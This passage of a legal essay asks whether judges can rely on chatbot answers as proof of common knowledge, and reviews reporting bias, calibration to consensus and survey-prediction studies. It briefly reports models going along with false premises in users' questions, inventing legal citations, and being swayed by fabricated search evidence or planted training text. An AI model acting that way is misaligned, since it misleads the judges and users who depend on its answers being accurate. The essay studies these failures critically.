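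Bellin and Ferguson thought that courts were making these decisions haphazardly. They proposed that judges ask whether whoever runs an online source knows the subject and has a reason to keep the source accurate, and whether the source is free of any bias that matters to the case. Google has a reason to keep Google Maps accurate, because drivers who get lost will switch to something else. Bias matters only if it favours the side asking for notice. Police might want to understate crime, for example, so a defence lawyer could still use police figures to show that a neighbourhood had a lot of it. Under the proposal, judges would also consider a source's record of errors and any disclaimers it carries, and would refuse notice if there was a real reason to doubt it. They would keep a dated copy of the source, since web pages change.

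These tests explain fairly well why courts treat the two sites differently. Anonymous volunteers write Wikipedia, and a party to a lawsuit could edit an entry the night before a hearing. A typical entry may still be reliable, but Rule 201 requires more than a source that is usually right, because the other side may have no chance to expose an error.

### A chatbot's answer as proof of general knowledge

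A judge deciding what people in the district generally know has only one person's impressions to go on, and that person has a lawyer's education. The best case for using a language model under the first route is that it has learned from the writing of a vast number of people. Judges may already consult almost anything, including material that would be inadmissible as evidence, when they decide whether a fact is suitable for judicial notice. So a judge could use a model to check a hunch about what the public knows, let the parties comment on the exchange, and never show the answer to a jury.

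But as with niobium, a correct answer would not show what people know. Suppose a judge asks whether passengers on domestic flights go through customs, and the model correctly answers that they do not. Its training text may have included both travellers' stories and customs regulations, so the judge could not use the answer to draw the First Circuit's distinction between knowing a fact from ordinary life and deducing it from the law.

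The judge would have to ask the model how many adults in the district know the fact, and would need some record of how accurate such estimates are. A good record on national estimates might not be enough, because national figures are of little use for deciding whether San Franciscans know what Mission Street is like.

### A chatbot as an unquestionable source

The second route does not depend on what the public knows. A model's supporters could make a respectable case on Bellin and Ferguson's three questions. The model's training covers far more subjects than any encyclopedia, it has no stake in the lawsuit, and its developer loses customers if it is often wrong. Rule 201 also does not exclude answers computed by a machine. Courts accept driving times from Google Maps, for example.

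Errors in a chatbot's answers about common knowledge are harder to discover than errors in a map. A driver learns that a road is closed on reaching it. Somebody who asks a chatbot whether most people know that thick-coated dogs suffer in the heat will probably never find out if the answer is wrong, so the risk of losing customers is a weaker check on such mistakes. Bellin and Ferguson also valued that Google Maps "does not change its story based on the inquirer". ChatGPT's answers in *Ross* changed with the wording of the question. An opposing lawyer could cite that as a reason to question the source, and under Rule 201 one good reason is enough.

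A language model will be right about many simple facts, but a court hardly needs it for those. If the model gives the atomic number of niobium or the distance to Baltimore, the judge can confirm the answer in seconds from a periodic table or a map and take judicial notice on that basis. The model has helped the judge find the fact, as a librarian might. When no such source exists, as with the temperature inside a partly shaded car with its windows down, the court has only the model's answer, and the other side has the most reason to dispute it.

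A court might treat a language model like any other reference work for a narrow class of facts if its developer kept one version fixed, so that both sides could put the same questions to it, and independent testers published its error rate on those facts. An all-purpose chatbot answering an open question is far from meeting these conditions.

### ChatGPT and the lawyers' fees

A federal court in New York considered a chatbot's answers on a factual matter in *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education*, decided on 22 February 2024. The Cuddy Law Firm had won a case under special education law and asked for its fees. According to the legal news site Above the Law, the firm argued that the rates courts usually awarded in such cases were too low. It relied on two published sources on lawyers' rates, among other things, and offered ChatGPT-4's answers as a cross-check.

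Judge Paul Engelmayer called the use of ChatGPT-4 to cross-check attorneys' fees "misbegotten at the jump". *Court Rejects Use of ChatGPT-4 as a Cross-Check in Plaintiff Attorneys’ Fees*, a commentary from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, stresses that the lawyers had not explained what inputs they gave the chatbot. It also mentions ChatGPT's reputation at the time for inventing legal citations.

The dispute was about reasonable fees, not judicial notice, so the decision sets no rule for Rule 201. But it involved a similar kind of fact. The going rate for a lawyer depends on what many people charge and pay, just as common knowledge depends on what many people know, and in both cases someone has to collect the data. A cross-check is also useful only if it is independent of what it checks. Without the inputs, the judge could not tell whether ChatGPT had derived its number from the surveys the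 firm had already cited, from lawyers' advertisements, or from a figure in the question.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

A chatbot's answer can also reach a jury without judicial notice, if a party offers it as evidence. An expert witness who relies on AI has to show under Rule 702 that the methods are reliable, but that rule does not clearly apply when someone with no expertise reports what a machine produced. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries a summary of new work by Jeffrey Bellin, who co-wrote *Trial by Google*. Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

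The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close the gap by proposing Rule 707, which would have applied the reliability tests for experts to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. It published a draft in August 2025, and its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Many commenters thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. Some feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

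People also disagreed about whether the problem had arrived. One witness in the U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched for cases in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and found none. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the Committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because AI evidence also includes non-generative tools such as facial recognition, which courts encountered well before anyone considered quoting a chatbot.

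On 7 May 2026 the Committee decided not to move the rule forward. It chose to consult technical specialists first about a revised draft, at a meeting that LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) dated to 15 October. The draft refers to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

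Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to AI systems. The rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them as proof that it is true. Bellin would change the definition of hearsay to include what an AI system told them, with exceptions for statements that there is good reason to trust. The Committee had thought the existing rule probably did not apply, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine.

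Neither approach would apply to a judge who types a question into ChatGPT while writing an opinion, because both deal with evidence that a party offers. The revised Rule 707 also has an exemption for judicial notice, which Furman gives in two slightly different versions. In the draft rule, the exemption covers facts that a court may notice under Rule 201. In the accompanying note, it applies when "the reliability of an AI process" is itself subject to notice. The draft rule would give a chatbot no special standing, because the fact would have to qualify on its own. Under the note, a court that considered a system's reliability beyond dispute could admit its answers without an expert, including answers that could not be checked against a calendar or map.

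## How the frequency of a claim in text shapes a model's answer

A survey could show what adults in Washington believe about dogs in hot cars, but judges seldom have one. A language model looks like a substitute because its training text comes from so many people. If people write what they believe and models learn what people write, then a model's answers should reflect what people believe. Both premises are partly true, but the first is weakest for things everybody knows.

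### Why repetition makes a claim more probable

Each adjustment in pretraining raises the probability that the model gives to the word that came next in a text. Suppose the training text contains "If you smash a mirror, you will have" 1,000 times, followed 900 times by "seven years of bad luck" and 100 times by "a mess to clean up". Each case makes its own ending more probable, and the adjustments balance when the model gives the superstition a probability of 90%.

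The balance point comes from the penalty that developers use, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct continuation. If the model gives the superstition a probability of q, its average penalty is:

−0.9 × log q − 0.1 × log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.9. The formula doesn't include whether the claim is true or how many people believe it, so the result would be the same if one person had written all 900 sentences.

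Real models use the same internal numbers to handle all text instead of keeping a separate tally for each sentence, so a discussion of broken mirrors in other words also affects the answer. The answer also depends on how the software picks words. If it always takes the most probable continuation, one with a probability of 51% will appear every time.

### From believers to mentions

A rough formula separates what people believe from what ends up in the training text:

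mentions of a claim = believers × chance that a believer writes it × copies made

In an invented example, 95% of a population of one million hold a dull belief and the other 5% hold an exciting one that contradicts it.

| | Dull belief | Exciting belief |
|---|---|---|
| Believers | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance that a believer writes it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Original texts | 95 | 500 |
| Copies of each, including the original | 2 | 10 |
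| Mentions | 190 | 5,000 |

The minority belief has one-nineteenth as many believers as the majority belief, but each believer produces 500 times as many mentions on average, so the minority belief gets 26 times as many mentions. Mentions would be a fair guide to popularity only if the average number of mentions per believer were about the same for every belief, and nobody keeps records of that.

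The formula also leaves out people who write a claim without believing it, such as novelists, advertisers and anyone correcting a myth.

### The obvious goes unwritten

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared how common things are in real life with how often they are mentioned in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" appeared 18 million times, and the same phrases with "spleen" only 47,000 times, although nearly everyone has a spleen. Motorcycles in the United States crashed about 101,000 times in 2006 and planes 83 times, but plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often.

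Gordon and Van Durme called this gap reporting bias and traced it to two habits. First, writers leave out what readers already know or can work out. The philosopher Paul Grice had described this as a principle of conversation, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Second, people write about what interests them. A writer will mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. Some knowledge is hardly ever written down, such as the fact that an object cannot be in two places at once.

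Writers expect readers to already have common knowledge, so a belief may appear less often in text as more people come to share it and realise that they do.

Word counts alone do not show how a trained model will answer. People write about murder more than breathing without thinking it is more common, and a model might infer this. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) tested three early models against American statistics on how often people do things like blink, eat and die. The models estimated some everyday actions better than word counts did, but they exaggerated rare events even beyond their frequency in text. One model's top completion of "The person is" was "killed". On a standard measure of distance from the real frequencies, where zero is a perfect match, word counts scored 2.94 and the models scored between 3.08 and 3.77.

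*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models mainly have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. Models correctly gave impossible events low scores, because almost nobody writes about them.

Collecting more text may not solve the problem. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from captioned images. Someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the 37 people in it. In one huge collection of web captions, only about 0.1% used words such as "left of" to describe where something was. Open-source models scored 54 points below people on average in tests of counting, negation, position and the order of events. More captions, larger models and translated captions from other languages did not close the gap. Asking annotators for the missing details did help. The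 tests covered reasoning about images rather than public beliefs, but people's habit of leaving things out affects a large collection of text as much as a small one.

A model may also have learned an unstated fact but fail to use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models everyday problems with a hidden requirement. In the title's example, the requirement is that you must bring your car to wash it there. Irrelevant numbers led the models to do calculations, and the models failed more often when there were more numbers. In many of the failures the researchers followed up, the model could supply the missing fact once they removed the misleading framing. So a bad answer is weak evidence that the training text lacked the fact.

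### Copies and missing writers

How often a claim appears in text depends on publishers, advertisers and people who share things, and a claim can be repeated without more people believing it. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of asking which company makes "the objectively best razor a man can get". Models often answer "Gillette", probably because its advertising slogan appears so often in their training data. The correct answer is that no razor is objectively the best, and most people would presumably agree if asked.

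Developers usually remove duplicate pages before training. That reduces the problem, but a filter for duplicates will miss a slogan quoted on thousands of otherwise different pages. It also cannot detect whether the writers of two similar sentences formed the belief independently or one copied the other. Somebody who wants to influence models can exploit this by planting text.

For people who never publish anything, the second factor in the formula is zero, so their beliefs reach the training text only if someone else describes them. Gordon and Van Durme give an early example from Cyc, a database of everyday knowledge built by hand. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that period in its records were famous. A model trained on the web has far more text, but that text still comes from people with the time, language and internet access to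 write it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that models still fail on cultural, specialist and time-dependent knowledge that rarely appears in text, even though larger models have improved average results.

Adding another large web collection may add little variety to a model's training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared five training datasets assembled by different groups. They counted how many documents in each dataset were relevant to the same trivia questions. The ranking of questions from most to least covered was nearly identical across the datasets, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

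Old text is a problem too. When Barack Obama was president, the web still contained many statements that George Bush was. Likewise, a belief can remain in the training text for decades after most people have abandoned it.

### How frequency affects what models recall

The second premise, that models learn what people write, has better support. Kandpal and colleagues tested it by counting documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

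People who could read the relevant passage did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply where the original text had contained many relevant documents. This is good evidence of cause and effect, although the document counts were rough. In a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

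Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, extended the work to 38 models. They asked each for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and accurate. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted this equation:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text. The S-shaped function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. Because of the logarithms, going from 100 works to 1,000 adds the same amount inside the brackets as going from 100,000 to a million. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74% to 94% within single families of models.

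Topics with more literature also offer more real works to name, so S measures more than repetition. Even so, the equation points to a problem with using a model to measure public belief. A larger model can recall a fact that a smaller one misses even if both learned from the same text, so the answer can change with the model's size while the public's beliefs stay the same.

The wording of a question matters as well. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separated how often text mentions a person or thing from how often it uses a particular name for it. Both were linked to accuracy in all the models examined that had open training data. A lawyer who asks about something by its official name may therefore get a worse answer than one who uses its everyday name. However, *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model's knowledge during training and found that frequency alone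 did not determine which facts it gained and lost. When a fact appears in training may also matter.

### Trivia that people know and models miss

If models had absorbed what ordinary people know, they should do well in a pub quiz. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) built TriviaRoomQA, a test made from questions that people had written for human players. They gave it to 30 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

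The 30 models did well on history, geography and mathematics and worse on celebrities, music, films and news. On each of music, films, people and news, 18 scored below 50%. All 30 could give the diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India. Only four could identify what is on the pin that Katniss receives from a merchant in *The Hunger Games*, though far more people have presumably read or watched *The Hunger Games* than know the sphere's diameter.

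The amount of text about a subject cannot be the whole explanation, because celebrities and songs are widely covered online. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopedias and teaching materials repeat the same historical facts in a stable form, while details of popular culture are more scattered. The models also did worse on questions about recent decades. When the researchers gave each decade from the 1950s to the 2020s equal weight, accuracy on news rose to 64%, but accuracy on music was only 41%. Recency may therefore explain much of the weakness on news, but not the weakness on music.

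The researchers also put 3,300 of the questions to the models in six languages. Average accuracy ranged from 51% in English and French to 45% in Dutch. On average, a model gave mixed results on 52% of the questions, answering correctly in some languages but not in others. That figure overstates how much knowledge depends on language, because a model guessing independently in each language would get mixed results on about 82% of questions. A stricter count found 181 questions, or 5.5%, that at least ten models got right in English and wrong in at least three of the other languages, even though the language of a question does not affect whether a fact is commonly known in Brussels.

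In one comparison, five French-speaking colleagues of the researchers answered questions on the models' six best and six worst topics. The models did better than the people on their best topics, which included world cities and Alan Turing, and worse on their worst, which included French cheeses and the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard. Choosing topics by the models' scores made both results likely, so the effect of difficulty is more informative. On the models' worst topics, people did worse as the questions got harder, but the models scored close to chance even on questions for beginners. A model's failure on an easy question about cheese is therefore weak evidence that French people don't know the answer. The test did not include the leading commercial models, which may do better.

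### When the frequent claim is false

Some false claims are common in text because many people believe them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer incorrectly because of a myth or misconception. They called a model's false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the training text makes it likely. A model that predicts its training text better should produce more imitative falsehoods, even though it should make fewer errors in tasks such as long multiplication.

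The results fitted this prediction. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered a question about smashing a mirror by explaining what a mirror is, while the largest answered that it brings seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The best model tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. The researchers had dropped many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the test exaggerated how often it would repeat myths in ordinary use.

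Lin and colleagues chose questions that some people would get wrong but didn't measure how many, so their results don't show whether a model that repeats misconceptions is a good guide to what people believe. GPT-3 also answered that the US government caused the 9/11 attacks and that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics. The first is a conspiracy theory that its believers write about at length. The second comes from science fiction, and its many mentions come more from Isaac Asimov's readers than from people who believe it. Both resemble the exciting belief in the table above.

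Current models do much better on TruthfulQA. FutureAGI's *What Is TruthfulQA?* puts leading models above 85% on a multiple-choice version in May 2026 and describes that version as essentially saturated. But the questions and answers have been public since 2021, so models may have trained on them. The multiple-choice format also gives away some answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on the original version without using the questions. The test's creators responded with a new version. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that models scored about the same on both, which suggests that they had not been relying on the flaw. But the wording of the answers in the new version also contains clues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports a score of 68.9% on two-choice questions, where guessing would score 50%, from six features of that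 wording, such as length, hedging and whether an answer opens with a denial.

### What post-training and search change

Lin and colleagues thought that training models on something other than imitation of web text would do more for truthfulness than making them larger. Post-training does this by rewarding some answers over others. In one common form, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. In the ideal case, the result for each possible answer is:

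new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ penalty strength)

Suppose pretraining gives the mirror superstition a probability of 80% and a correct answer 20%. If raters favour the correct answer enough for training to multiply its odds by twenty, its probability rises to 83%. Frequency still matters because it affects the starting probability. With the same rewards, a correct answer that began at 1% would reach only 17%.

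Training a model with rewards helps somebody who wants to know what happens when a mirror breaks. It is less helpful to somebody who wants to know how many people fear that a broken mirror brings bad luck, because the rewards reflect the judgments of raters and developers, who have no reason to make the model's answers match the share of the public holding each view. Strong rewards can also make a model give mostly one answer to a question that people would answer in several ways.

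Training a model to follow instructions may also make it more likely to go along with a user's mistakes. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models tend by default to follow false information in a user's question rather than correct it. Models followed it about 38% of the time when explicitly told to, and at a similar rate without the instruction. If a judge begins a question with "Since everybody knows that thick-coated dogs suffer more in the heat", a model may therefore build on the assumption instead of testing it.

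Live web search weakens the influence of training text in a different way. The software finds a few pages and gives the model their text along with the question. One good page can then outweigh a myth that appeared a million times in pretraining. Kandpal and colleagues found that supplying documents made models less dependent on how often a fact had appeared in training, although some dependence remained. In TriviaRoomQA, search raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 47% to 79%, but that of Llama-3.1-8B only from 51% to 63%. Mosolova and Seddah suspect that Qwen gained more because it writes better search queries.

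Larger models also seem to benefit from search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% on factual questions without search and 73% on a set of search tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% and 84%. The two sets contained different questions, so search may not account for the whole gain.

Search also gives great influence to whichever pages it happens to find. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that fabricated evidence made models more likely to accept misinformation. In one test, accuracy fell on false claims that GPT-4.1 had been able to identify beforehand. In a case study with GPT-5, the fabricated evidence also changed the model's advice. For questions about common knowledge, even an honest page may be the wrong kind of source unless it reports something like a poll.

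### Inferring what nobody states

The best reply to this is that models do more than count how often a claim appears. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers are less likely to mention the colour of things that have one typical colour. For example, "green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana", and an early model ranked green first when asked the colour of most bananas. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested whether larger models would make the same mistake, using 521 objects whose typical colours people had already judged.

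For objects with a single typical colour, choosing the colour that appeared most often beside the object's name in books gave the right answer 44% of the time. Small models did no better, but the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM reached 82% and 81% after seeing five examples. Across all the objects, the smallest PaLM model's answers correlated more closely with the word counts (0.62) than with human judgments (0.53). For the largest PaLM model, the correlation with word counts was slightly lower, at 0.60, and the correlation with human judgments was higher, at 0.66.

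Text contains indirect evidence that a simple count of claims misses. In Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass often breaks, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. Liu and colleagues suggest that a large model may also have learned how writers use the word "most". Books often mention green bananas but rarely state that most bananas are green. They acknowledge that the larger models may also have memorised longer passages that do state the usual colour.

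Models have a limited ability to infer things from their training text. *Connecting the Dots* reports that models can infer an underlying pattern from scattered pieces of that text, but *The Reversal Curse* reports that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

Bananas are also an easy case because nearly everyone knows their colour, so a model that infers the true colour has inferred the popular belief as well. When the public is wrong, a model has to infer the truth and the popular belief separately. Phrases such as "contrary to popular belief" offer some evidence of what people think, but each records one writer's impression, which is rarely based on a survey. Such impressions may still be useful, since Whiting and Watts's raters usually predicted the majority's view correctly. A model that combined many people's impressions might be more accurate than any one person, and researchers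 can test this by comparing its estimates with survey answers.

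## How well models predict what most people believe

Researchers have compared models with survey answers by asking a model whether it agrees with a statement, whether most people would agree, or what percentage would, or by having it answer as a series of invented people. The results depend heavily on the method, so a judge's wording of a question about common knowledge affects how much the answer should be trusted.

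### Calibration to truth and calibration to consensus

A model is calibrated to truth if about 80% of the claims to which it assigns 80% confidence are true, and likewise at other levels of confidence. It is calibrated to consensus if, when it estimates that 80% of people agree with a claim, about 80% of them do. Testing the first requires facts about the world, while testing the second requires a survey.

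A model can have one kind without the other. In this example the shares of believers are invented:

| Claim | Share of people who believe it | Reasonable confidence that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Parked cars heat up in the sun | 97% | 99% |
| Breaking a mirror brings bad luck | 25% | 1% |
| Niobium is the forty-first element | 5% | 99% |

A model that gave the figures in the right-hand column would be an excellent source on cars, mirrors and chemistry, but anyone who took its confidence as a measure of public belief would think nearly everybody knows about niobium and hardly anybody is superstitious about mirrors. A model that gave the middle column would describe the public correctly, but a chemistry student who relied on it would fail. The two columns nearly match for parked cars, so asking a question like Judge Deahl's cannot show which kind of calibration a model has; that requires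 claims on which the public is mistaken or uninformed.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If people agreed with 70% of statements on average, a model that answered "70%" every time would be perfectly calibrated to consensus, but its answers would not distinguish widely accepted statements from less accepted ones. Researchers therefore also measure how much a model's estimates differ from the survey results, or whether the two are correlated.

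### One respondent or a whole population

Nguyen and colleagues tested 35 language models on the 4,407 statements that Whiting and Watts's American raters had judged. Ten of the models were commercial, including GPT-5 and Claude 3 Opus. The other 25 were open-weight models with between 80 million and 180 billion parameters. As with the raters, they asked each model whether it agreed with each statement and whether it thought most people would. They put the two questions in separate chats, so that one answer could not influence the other, and told the model to begin with "yes" or "no". Where they could, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each word. Otherwise they asked the same question between 23 and 50 times and counted the answers.

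The researchers first treated each model as a single survey respondent, taking the word it gave the higher probability as its answer. They scored models the same way as people, combining how often a model's own answer matched the human majority with how often it correctly predicted that majority. By this measure, 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%. When compared with each participant on the 50 statements that person had rated, it outscored 64.5% of them, while Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third.

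Within a family of models, those ten times larger scored about 8.6 points higher on average, but newer models were not generally better. Flan-T5-XXL, a fairly small model from 2022, scored 80.4%, while GPT-5 scored 75.7%. A model's score also had no clear link to how often users of a public comparison site preferred its answers.

GPT-5 correctly predicted the majority view on 79.6% of statements, while its own answer matched that view on 71.9%. The three GPT-4 models also predicted the majority view better than their own answers matched it, but the older GPT-3.5 did worse. Models' own answers differed from their predictions about 10% of the time, mostly for aphorisms. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. With recent models, asking what most people think therefore seems a better way to learn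 about the public than asking whether a statement is right.

Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model as a population of imaginary people. If a model answered "yes" with a probability of 90%, they took this to mean that 90% of its imaginary people agreed. This let them compare each statement's commonsensicality score in the imaginary population with its score among real people. For example, 95% of GPT-3.5's imaginary people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", but only 40% expected others to agree. That gave the statement a score of 60%, compared with 83% among the human raters.

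The highest correlation between a model's scores and the human scores was .43, while the two halves of the human sample correlated at .60. GPT-4o's correlation was .13, and one model's was slightly negative. A formula that combined all 35 models explained 36% of the variation in the human scores, about twice as much as the best single model.

The figure of .60 understates the gap because it comes from half-samples. With the reliability of about .75 estimated earlier for the full sample, perfect estimates of the wider population's scores would correlate with the survey at about .87, the square root of .75. The best model's correlation was about half that. Perfect estimates would explain about 75% of the variation in the survey scores, and the 35 models together explained roughly half of that. But the researchers needed human answers to weight the models, and someone without a survey would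 not have them.

The models' predictions are weak partly because their answer distributions are too narrow. People divided fairly evenly on many statements, but most models gave "yes" a probability close to 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in post-training cause this narrowing.

The method of reading the answers also contributes to the measured error. Suppose 70% of people accept a statement and a model's training text makes this quite clear. The model should then give "yes" a probability near 100% when asked "do you think most people would agree?" Treating that probability as a share of people counts the model's confidence as an error. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical reason to expect a word's probability to match a share of the population. They relied on other studies in which this method had worked, and they never asked the models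 for a percentage.

The study has other limits. It scored the models against the same small sample of American online workers, so another group might have produced a different majority on closely divided statements. Nearly all the models date from 2022 to 2024. The scores also changed with the instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was an independent participant in an academic survey and should ignore what the researchers might want, its score rose from 75.2% to 81.3%, which moved it past the median person. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5's score from 76.8% to 63.7%.

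### Asking for an average or a percentage

Models do much better when researchers ask them directly for a figure. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate 37 behaviours are in 15 situations, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating on a scale from 0 to 9. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the real averages and were closer to them than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96% of the participants.

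The comparison with individuals favors the models, because only the models were asked to predict the average. A participant who doesn't mind swearing may still know that others disapprove of it. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely a report of a shared norm. That is probably true to a degree, but a fairer comparison would have asked people to predict the average too. The 89% figure does not depend on this comparison and is impressive by itself.

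Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models about consensus most directly. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, they gave sixteen models a description of a population and a survey question, and asked what percentage would choose each answer. Thirteen models stated percentages. The three smallest could not do so reliably, so the researchers used those models' word probabilities instead. None of the models could search the web.

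To make the errors easy to interpret, the researchers worked out how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate estimate. If θ is the true share choosing an answer, a single person's response to the question has variance

V = sum of θ × (1 − θ) over all the answers

and the model's worth in respondents is

r = V ÷ G

where G is the model's squared error, added up over the answers, and both quantities are averages over many questions. For a question that splits people 60 to 40, V is 0.48. A random sample of 100 people would typically miss each share by about 4.9 percentage points, and a sample of 23 people by about 10.

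On 961 questions from seven established survey programmes, the models predicted the results about as accurately as a random sample of 6 to 23 respondents would. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate. Some of these surveys may have been in the training text, so Bang and colleagues added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after all the models had been trained. On these, the models were as accurate as samples of 7 to 49 respondents. They probably did better because most of the new polls came from the United States and western Europe. Even a sample of 49 has a typical error of about 7 percentage points on a question that splits 60 to 40.

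A simple guess that divided the percentages equally among the answers was worth 4 respondents. Borrowing another population's real answers to the same question was worth 10, more than any of the five open models. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth between 13 and 79 respondents on six of the survey programmes and 345 on the seventh, the General Social Survey, an often-cited American survey whose published results it had probably memorised in part. That wouldn't harm a judge who relied on the model, but if a survey has already answered the question, the judge can cite the survey.

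Models also make some large errors that the average doesn't show. The best model did better than 23 respondents on three-quarters of the questions, but the tenth of questions on which it did worst accounted for half of its total squared error. A user who sees only the percentage cannot easily tell a good estimate from a bad one.

An error of 7 or 10 points would matter little to a comedian who wants to know whether most of an audience will get a joke, but it would matter to a court that wants to know whether 95% of local adults recognise a danger, since the real figure might be 85%. However, pollsters mostly ask about matters that divide people, so errors may be smaller for plain facts that almost everyone accepts.

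Combining a model with a small survey can give much better estimates than using the model alone. On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a survey of about 31 people when it was given no results, and of about 50 when the prompt included the results of half the poll's other questions. For particular groups, such as older people or Republicans, its estimates were as accurate as a survey of 27 members of the group, or 163 when the researchers supplied the result for the whole population.

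### Three legal experiments repeated with models

American law often depends on what a reasonable person would do or understand, and judges usually have to guess. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) gives the most favourable evidence that models could help. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor, used up to eight models to repeat three published studies of ordinary people's judgments, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

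The researcher ran each question in a new session with no memory of the others. In the main version, he also told the model to answer as an invented person, such as a married 61-year-old homeowner with a high-school education. In the first study, on negligence, each invented person judged four accident stories, one per session. In the second, on consent, he randomly assigned each person one of two versions of a story. Because no session included both versions, a model could not adjust its answers to produce the contrast he seemed to want.

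In a study of negligence, people judged someone who caused an accident after skipping a precaution. Their judgments were 5.0 points harsher on a 21-point scale when 90% of others took the precaution than when 10% did. Whether the precaution was cheap enough to be worth taking made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could have been chance. Legal textbooks give much more weight to cost. Common practice also affected the models' judgments more than cost did, but the differences were 9.7 and 4.4 points, about two and four times as large as in people.

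Another study concerned a customer who bought something mainly to earn reward points. The shop assistant lied about what the product was in one version and about whether it earned points in the other. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he had consented more fully when told that lie. Seven of eight models reproduced each of these results. But the models' average consent ratings were lower, at 2.1 out of 7 for the lie about the product and 2.4 for the lie about points, compared with people's 3.7 and 4.7.

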